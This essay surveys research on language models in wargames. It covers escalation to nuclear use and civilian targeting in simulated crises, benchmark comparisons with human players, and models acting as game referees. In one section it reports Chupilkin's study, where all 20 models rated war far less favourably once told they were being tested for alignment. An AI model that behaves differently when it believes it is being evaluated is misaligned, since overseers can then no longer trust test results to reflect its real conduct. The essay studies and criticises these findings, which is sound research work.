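In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie, one of the researchers behind the SIGNAL study, instead attribute the escalation to the models' training text. The best-known books on nuclear strategy explain threats, commitment and resolve. Fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence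 depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training text. Panda and Reddie therefore ask strategists to write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on it.

Training text can explain why models know so much about escalation, but it doesn't easily explain why they differ, since companies train them on much of the same public writing. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went past nuclear hints in 40 turns. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people reward the answers they prefer. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for violence, which the threat of certain defeat can overcome, but he says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. The violence of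 GPT-4-Base in Rivera's games fits his account, since that model did not go through this stage.

The explanations can also be combined. A model told to win a dispute may draw on text about winning disputes in its training data, and its later training may determine how far it goes. In that case, League and Dawson's result would also support Panda and Reddie, because the aim the model was given would determine which part of its training data it draws on.

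League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. They would keep one version of one model and one scenario, then vary the aims and the form of the moves over a few hundred runs. With 400 runs, 100 in each box of the table above, the experiment would probably detect a change of about 14 percentage points in nuclear use caused by setting an aim. It could show whether an aim matters more with a menu than with free writing only if the difference between the two effects were about twice that large. The experiment would not test the effect of the training text. To do that, researchers could take two copies of an open-weight model, train one further on writing about ending wars, and have both play the same crisis.

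A thousand runs of a single model measure that model's habits very precisely, but they can't answer the wider question because every run shares the same bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Their plan therefore ends with a comparison of many models.

The results of a simulated crisis can depend on which language model is playing. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how often models chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, in 90 simulated crises. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. All three models tested also became more tolerant of civilian deaths as the crises went on. A study that tested only one model, or stopped after a few turns, would have missed one of these patterns.

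### One sentence about being tested

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a game as it would elsewhere. Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, tested a small part of that assumption in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost could each be low or high, which gives 32 versions of the scenario. Every model rated each version ten times, then ten more times with an added sentence stating that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

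The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings with it. Most of this shift came from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support. The change in the relative weight of civilian deaths was too small to distinguish from zero, so the shift is not clear evidence of greater concern for civilians.

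Chupilkin's models gave ratings instead of playing a game against an opponent, and the sentence was much blunter than any hint a player would find in a wargame. The study therefore doesn't show that Payne's models suspected a test, or that they would have acted differently if they had. A model might be more careful in an obvious exercise because it expects to be judged, or more violent because it assumes that nobody can die. A designer can check for extra caution by running the same game with and without Chupilkin's sentence.

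The study also used much newer models than Payne's, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models quickly and perhaps to play differently, and Claude Sonnet 4's style of play may not carry over to its successors.

### Playing against people and programs

Games between models show how the models behave, but not how well they play. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared models with people, mostly through questions about positions from real games. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,208 questions drawn from a Chinese online platform where people and programs fight battles with from three units a side to a hundred or more. About 150 people answered the questions, including beginners, experienced players, national-level competitors and instructors in military strategy.

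| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation on the map | 79.9 | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
| Reading an opponent's attitude to risk and reward | 77.9 to 85.7 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Proposing a plan | 45.0 (average), 80.7 (expert), 92.3 (elite) | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

The models did worst at judging a complicated situation as a whole, where people scored 86 and the best model scored 38. They recognised opponents willing to wait for a long-term reward about as well as people did, but were much worse at predicting what a risk-taker would do. Similarly, Payne found that his models often foresaw danger but still predicted restraint.

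The scores for plans are the least reliable, because another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, awarded them, and one of the four competing models was from the same family. That model came third. The scorer also gave points for clear and complete explanations, which language models tend to write well. This may be part of the reason the two best models beat the average person by more than ten points.

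Yin and colleagues also built a player around a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model set objectives, and fixed rules turned them into a plan. In 16 scenarios the player won an average of 63 per cent of its games against the platform's demonstration program for Blue, but only 19 per cent against the one for Red. Such a large gap in the same scenarios suggests that Red was the easier side or had the better program, so the overall average of about 41 per cent is a poor measure of the model's skill.

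These models all date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the scores do not reflect current models. The scores also come from battles between small units, which have definite winners. Beating a demonstration program at moving tanks does not show that a player, human or model, can judge whether Beijing would accept an offer of talks.

### Leaders, advisers and prompts

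Panda and Reddie argue that a game played only by models is not a wargame. They see a wargame as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, and they consider it a "category error" to call machine play a wargame. Such games produce data on language models, as Payne's work on what he calls machine psychology does, but they reveal little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

League and Dawson accept that last point but want to widen the definition to cover any decision-maker. They argue that a game would still be a wargame if Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, played in it, and that anyone who wanted to know how the starship would act in a crisis would have to include him. Perla's definition allows this because it does not say that players must be human. The disagreement is partly about the word "wargame", and a sponsor can settle it by naming the decision-maker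 the game is meant to represent.

Models are weak evidence of how a human leader would decide. Lamparth's teams found them more aggressive than experts, who were not national leaders themselves. Models may also repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a Cold War superpower may likewise be repeating what it has read. Payne's tournament is some evidence against pure repetition, because the real Cold War crises ended without nuclear use and the simulated ones did not. But strategists of the time also wrote a great deal about limited nuclear strikes, so the models could still have been repeating those ideas.

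*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, takes a more favourable view. It describes model runs in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military targets, and in which stalemates and pauses were more common than victories. Its author reports reaching similar conclusions through tabletop exercises. The agreement is some evidence for these conclusions, but the same analyst drew both sets and may have built similar assumptions into both. Payne's games, by contrast, all produced a winner, but this difference is probably due largely to the rules, since his program declared a winner by counting territory.

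The case is stronger when the decision-maker is a person with an AI adviser. Drinkall lists American defence programmes that already use language models to support planning. One of them, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operational plans and test courses of action in automated wargames. How a model ranks its options in a crisis matters directly here, because an officer may choose from its list. But Payne's models were told they were President Alpha or Premier Beta and acted alone, whereas an adviser answers a staff officer's question and a person decides what to do with the answer. A model that escalates readily as a premier may give cautious advice to a colonel, so both roles need testing.

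An experiment on advice could present many four-person Blue cabinets with the same collision from the island crisis. Some cabinets would have no adviser, some would have a model instructed to protect the tankers, and others would have the same model instructed only to answer questions. The analysts would compare how many cabinets sent a second destroyer and record whether the players followed the advice, argued with it or ignored it. If the two groups with advisers behaved differently, the instruction would be the likely cause. If both groups sent a second destroyer more often than the cabinets without an adviser, the model would probably be making that choice more likely under either instruction.

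The researchers would have to use the same version of the model throughout, because companies sometimes update their systems without announcing it. League and Dawson suggest storing models on local computers for this reason, and to handle classified scenarios. But the experiment may then leave out the newest models, which are the ones a real government might consult.

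## AI as game master and analyst

Designers have also used language models to do the work of the control group. A model that plays Red chooses only one side's moves, but a model in the control group can write the scenario, decide what every side's moves achieve and tell each team what it sees. Downes-Martin thought these powers made human adjudicators the strongest players in a game.

Computers have calculated combat losses for decades, as the STORM campaign simulation does. With language models, software can now also read an order, weigh the arguments for it and describe the result. The US Army War College uses language models to write detailed scenarios, according to War Room, its online journal. The college needs a steady supply of crisis scenarios because it wants its students to practise building campaigns many times.

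A model can write a page of background in seconds, but every detail it adds is an assumption. It might give an island in the scenario a defence treaty only because many such stories have one. Someone on the staff still has to check the page with the sponsor's question in mind.

Other software analyses the record of play. ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025), a talk at a military training conference, proposed that language models summarise the players' discussions as they happen, pick out the key moments and turn research objectives into data-collection plans. Students can use such tools too. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that American marines and other service members are due to fight an AI-controlled opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups,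 then review their play with the help of a language model. A wrong summary would do less harm there than in a report to a sponsor, because the players were present and can correct it.

### A zombie outbreak with a software referee

By mid-2026 people could play whole games in which software made the rulings. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* reviews one of them, *The Great Panic*, played on a platform called Providence. The game is based on Max Brooks's novel *World War Z*, in which a zombie plague spreads around the world. The reviewer played the United States and came second to Russia.

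Each turn, the reviewer received a private briefing and invented headlines, negotiated with the other teams and then submitted two public actions. In the first turn, the United States offered three trillion dollars of emergency money to states that accepted federal authority. It also proposed a joint task force to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which no player represented. The next turn's headlines reported that the emergency money had run into "turbulence" and that the task force had been agreed. The reviewer then made almost the same proposal to the African Union, and the headlines reported another agreement.

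Two agreements prove little, and a human umpire might have allowed both. But a player who finds that one kind of offer works will keep making it. The results then reflect what the software accepts, which may have little to do with what South-East Asian governments would accept.

The reviewer had played the same game before with Brooks as guest referee. A designer could therefore give the same orders to a human referee and to the software, and compare their rulings. Shorter games make such tests easier. Alastair Kocho-Williams has built one for research and teaching, *The Great Awakening*, which takes 45 to 60 minutes with software as the referee, according to Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*.

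### One action, four ways of ruling

In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), Daniel Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy called the Long Game Project, compared several software referees on the same actions. He was mainly interested in how AI systems grade other AI systems' work, and chose a game as his test because it also has no answer key.

The actions came from nine plays of an exercise about the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Seven roles, including the AI company, the investigators and a regulator, act over six month-long turns. A fixed script supplied all the moves, 42 in each play and 378 in total. Each action included the player's stated odds of success and a list of arguments for and against.

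The exercise's rulebook turns the stated odds into a target number for a twenty-sided die:

target = round((100 − stated odds) ÷ 5) + 1

The target stays between 1 and 20. The program rolls the die and adds the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to three points either way. It may also add an adjustment for the player's resources. The action succeeds if the total reaches the target.

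If a player claims a 60 per cent chance, the target is 40 ÷ 5 + 1, or 9. Twelve of the die's twenty faces show 9 or more, so the odds match the claim until the program adds the adjustment. In Epstein's example the adjustment is +2, so the player needs only a 7 and the chance rises to 70 per cent. The player has presumably already considered the arguments when making the claim, so the rule counts them twice. This may be why the average claim was 58.5 per cent while the average chance under the rulebook was 74.3 per cent.

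In the example the die shows 10, the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the target. It set the target at 12 with no adjustment to the roll, so the action failed. Under the rulebook any roll of 7 or more succeeds, and under Gemini's ruling only 12 or more. Gemini's ruling cuts the chance of success from 70 to 45 per cent, but it changes the result on only five faces of the die, or one roll in four. A count of changed results therefore understates how far two umpires disagree about the odds.

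Epstein used four methods of adjudication. Under rigid adjudication, the rulebook's numbers applied unchanged. Under semi-rigid adjudication, a model started from those numbers and could adjust them if it gave reasons. Under free adjudication, the model set its own numbers and treated the player's odds as one more claim. The last method imitated the matrix game's group estimate with a panel of four models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI.

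Each panel member gave a target and an adjustment to the roll, which are misleading if read separately. On one action, two members chose targets of 11 and 17, but the first added 3 to the roll and the second added 9, so both required a roll of 8. Epstein therefore converted each member's numbers into a chance of success and took the median.

He also gave the actions a second time to two of the models, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the same rolls:

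| Who set the numbers | Successes out of 378 | Results that differ from the rulebook's | Results that changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | 0 | None, by design |
| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Opus 5, judging freely | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
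| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | Not repeated |

In one play of 42 actions, Opus would contradict itself about once when it adjusted the rulebook's number and six or seven times when it judged freely. The gap was smaller for Gemini, which changed the same number of results under both methods in three of the nine plays. Neither model contradicted itself more often in any play when it adjusted the rulebook's number. Some improvement was bound to occur because a model that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary, so the new information is the size of the gap.

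When the models judged freely, replacing one with the other changed 17.5 per cent of results, but about 14.7 percentage points of that would be expected without a change of model, because the same model's rulings vary. The remaining 2.8 points, like the 3.3 left under semi-rigid adjudication, are too small for nine plays to confirm. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should therefore choose the adjudication method before comparing models.

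The panel changed 40 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8. Its success rate was 74 per cent, against 72 per cent under the rulebook, so comparing the two rates would reveal almost no bias. But the 40 changed results would have altered the game for the players who took those actions.

Epstein expected the panel to differ from the rulebook most often where its members disagreed most, but it did so in about one ruling in ten regardless of how much they disagreed. Members could answer that they were not sure, but none did in more than 1,500 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56 per cent. Downes-Martin expected the same fault in senior officers.

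### Counting the rulings behind a finding

One of the published exercise's four findings was that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of nine plays under the rulebook and in all nine with the panel as umpire. Epstein counted the rulings that could affect each finding, and 15 of the 378 could affect this one. When he re-ran the two models under both methods, the number of plays with this outcome rose in one of the four re-runs and fell in the other three.

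Another finding, that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine plays under every umpire's first run, and a repeat run overturned it in only one. Four findings are too few to establish a general rule, but any analyst with a log can count the rulings behind a finding. In the island crisis, for example, a claim that escorts lead to collisions would rest on a single ruling.

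The study does not measure whether a ruling was correct. The umpires that changed most results might have made the best rulings, and nobody knows how often a human umpire would contradict himself on the same 378 actions. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of them without seeing the models' answers. That would show whether the models rule as wargamers do, but not whether the wargamers are right.

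The players were scripts, so they did not react when a result changed. In a real game, reversing one ruling in the second turn would change the orders in the third, so the effect on the whole play could be much larger or could fade. The models also had less information than a human umpire would, since each received the scenario, the action, the players' current resources and its own earlier rulings, but not the whole game. The evidence comes from one exercise with a small set of recurring actors.

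The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Epstein tested his own company's exercise, and the company could profit if more people adopt these methods. He discloses this financial interest. One of the umpires was a Claude model, and he discloses that Claude also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text. Outsiders can ask him for the logs but can't obtain the game software, so an independent team would have to build its own version.

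### Global 21

The Naval War College tried software on a far larger scale in Global 21, a game it ran for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026) call it the largest and most sophisticated game in the college's history in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. They work in or with the department that ran it, so their complaints about their own tools deserve more weight than their praise.

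The college used Virtual Wizard, a set of simulation programs, to help the umpires work out which surface ships each side could find and follow. It covered only some of the ships, and human umpires could respond to events while it ran. The college also used MAGE, which the Air Force Wargaming Institute built to analyse play with generative AI. Staff uploaded records to MAGE during the game, and it suggested findings related to the game's research questions. Such tools sort and summarise records, though the article calls them "super intelligence". The college kept MAGE's findings apart from those of its human analysts and compared the two sets afterwards. This was sensible, because analysts who had read MAGE's findings first would probably have looked for the same things.

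The simulation disrupted the game's timetable. Umpires at the college normally work out results during a pause between turns, usually overnight, and a detailed simulation has to run in that pause. Somebody has to check its output, explain strange results and turn the numbers into a report that players can use. The simulation may also need decisions while it runs. For example, if a destroyer has orders to "stay close" to two tankers, someone has to give the program a distance, a course and a speed before it can move the ship.

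In Global 21 a few players served as the Battle Watch, standing in for the junior commanders who would make such choices at sea. They worked within the orders their own side had written. In the island crisis, this would let a Blue player decide what "close" meant, which the control group had previously decided for Blue. But the analysts also had to record which decisions came from the Battle Watch and which from the commanders. Otherwise, a junior player's choice of two miles could appear in the report as the admiral's plan.

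Compton and colleagues also warn that a model's requirements can start to shape the game. If a simulation takes an hour, about half the time the college's umpires usually have for a move, designers may be tempted to build turns around it. The simulation also requires the size of each salvo and the shape of each formation. A control group busy with these details has less attention for the sponsor's question, which may be how a fleet commander weighs one region against another.

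The AI analysis tools could summarise what people had written, but they had trouble recognising which player decisions mattered, combining evidence from different kinds of records and picking out the important events in a large battle.

The missed signal in the island crisis shows why this is hard. Blue's players never discussed the launchers that Red sent back to barracks, because nobody told them. A program that looks for the most discussed topics will report the argument over the destroyer and miss the signal, which appears only as a discrepancy between Red's orders, the control group's log and Blue's briefing. A model might do well if asked to compare every order with the other side's briefing, but an analyst would first have to think of asking for that comparison.

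The software also needed more computers, specialists, staff and room. At this scale, and at least the first time, it enlarged the control group, which advocates hope it will shrink. The college intends to continue. U.S. Naval War College (2026) describes a meeting it held in Newport on 29 and 30 September as the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming. Two months earlier, 265 people had registered for its faculty conference on AI, which included several talks on wargaming, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses* (2026). Two majors studying at the college have also built an AI tool meant to show commanders possible moves and countermoves, the U.S. Naval War College reports. Attendance and new tools show interest, but they are not evidence that the tools improve a game's findings.

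### Many cheap runs

The main argument for using software in the control group is that people could play more often. ARI, an American advocacy group, says the present system of military wargaming "cannot iterate fast enough" and cannot grow to meet the need. Its post *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* describes a hypothetical exclusive game at the Pentagon in which substitutes fill the seats meant for four-star generals and undersecretaries.

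Software that replaces umpires saves the umpires' time but not that of the generals who play. Shorter games would do more to save the players' time. Suppose four people play a one-hour game with a software referee. If an outcome never occurred, they would need 59 plays to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its chance is below 5 per cent. That would take 236 hours of players' time in total, which many universities could manage. The same number of plays of a two-day game would take each player 118 days.

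More plays reduce only some kinds of error. A referee that contradicts itself on one action in seven makes any single play unreliable, but its harsh and generous rulings partly cancel over many plays. Repetition does not correct an estimate that is wrong in the same direction every time. If the true chance that the island's shipping companies give way to Red is 30 per cent and a model's estimate is 60 per cent, a thousand plays will show them giving way about 600 times.

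A year before Global 21, three members of the Naval War College's staff argued against computerised rulings in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025). In their view, people question a human umpire's ruling but tend to accept a computer's, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A detailed chart makes the result look scientific even when the data about a future war are guesses. The three also fear that players will try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about the enemy. A simulation needs a programmed response for every enemy ship and aircraft, and small errors in thousands of these responses add up. Commanders who learn to win against the programmed responses might even change real war plans accordingly.

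Each of Epstein's AI umpires wrote down a reason for every ruling, which many control groups do not do, and some human umpires refuse to give reasons at all. A written reason may not reflect how the model reached its ruling, and the same model may give a different reason if asked again, but analysts can at least check it for false facts. Older digital wargames often explain less. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* describes their rulings as largely opaque, notes that they give instructors no feedback, and identifies an opportunity for AI that can converse with its users.

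The three sceptics did accept some uses. Designers could simulate likely battles beforehand and give umpires a table of results, use models to work out which sensors can see which forces, and let AI search notes and surveys after play. Global 21 tried the sensor modelling and a version of the AI search, and two of the sceptics wrote up the results. The sceptics had thought sensor modelling best suited to simulation because it depends mostly on physics, but it disrupted the timetable because of the time and detail the program needed. This was a different problem from the false precision they had feared.

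According to Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)*, William Marcellino of RAND has a more basic worry that AI is blurring the line between wargames and simulations. A game with a software referee is still a wargame under Perla's definition, because people make the decisions that drive it. The distinction disappears when the same software also plays both sides, because an analyst can then run the whole thing overnight and may call the output a wargame.

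Margo Cohen doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game the way an expert does. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), she argues that professional games study how people decide, and that a model has no grudges, preferences or ordinary forgetfulness. These objections apply mainly to models as players. She also sees little evidence that a model can be trusted to keep a secret, which matters more for a game master, who knows everything each team is hiding.

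A designer can reduce that risk by using a separate copy of the model to write each team's briefing and giving it only what that team is allowed to know. The copy that briefs Blue then can't reveal Red's orders, because it never received them. But another program or person has to decide what Blue may know, and that decision caused the missed signal.

Her point about human reactions also partly applies to rulings, because four models trained on much of the same public writing are a poor substitute for a matrix game's human estimators, such as a former shipping manager and a maritime lawyer. The software could instead be used alongside them. After the game, it could rule on the shipowners' offer fifty times under each of two methods, and the analysts could compare the spread with the five human estimates. If the model's answers varied as widely as the people's, the sponsor would have another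 reason to study shipowners before relying on the result. If they were all near 60 per cent, the analysts would know only that the model was consistent and would still need to ask the shipowners.
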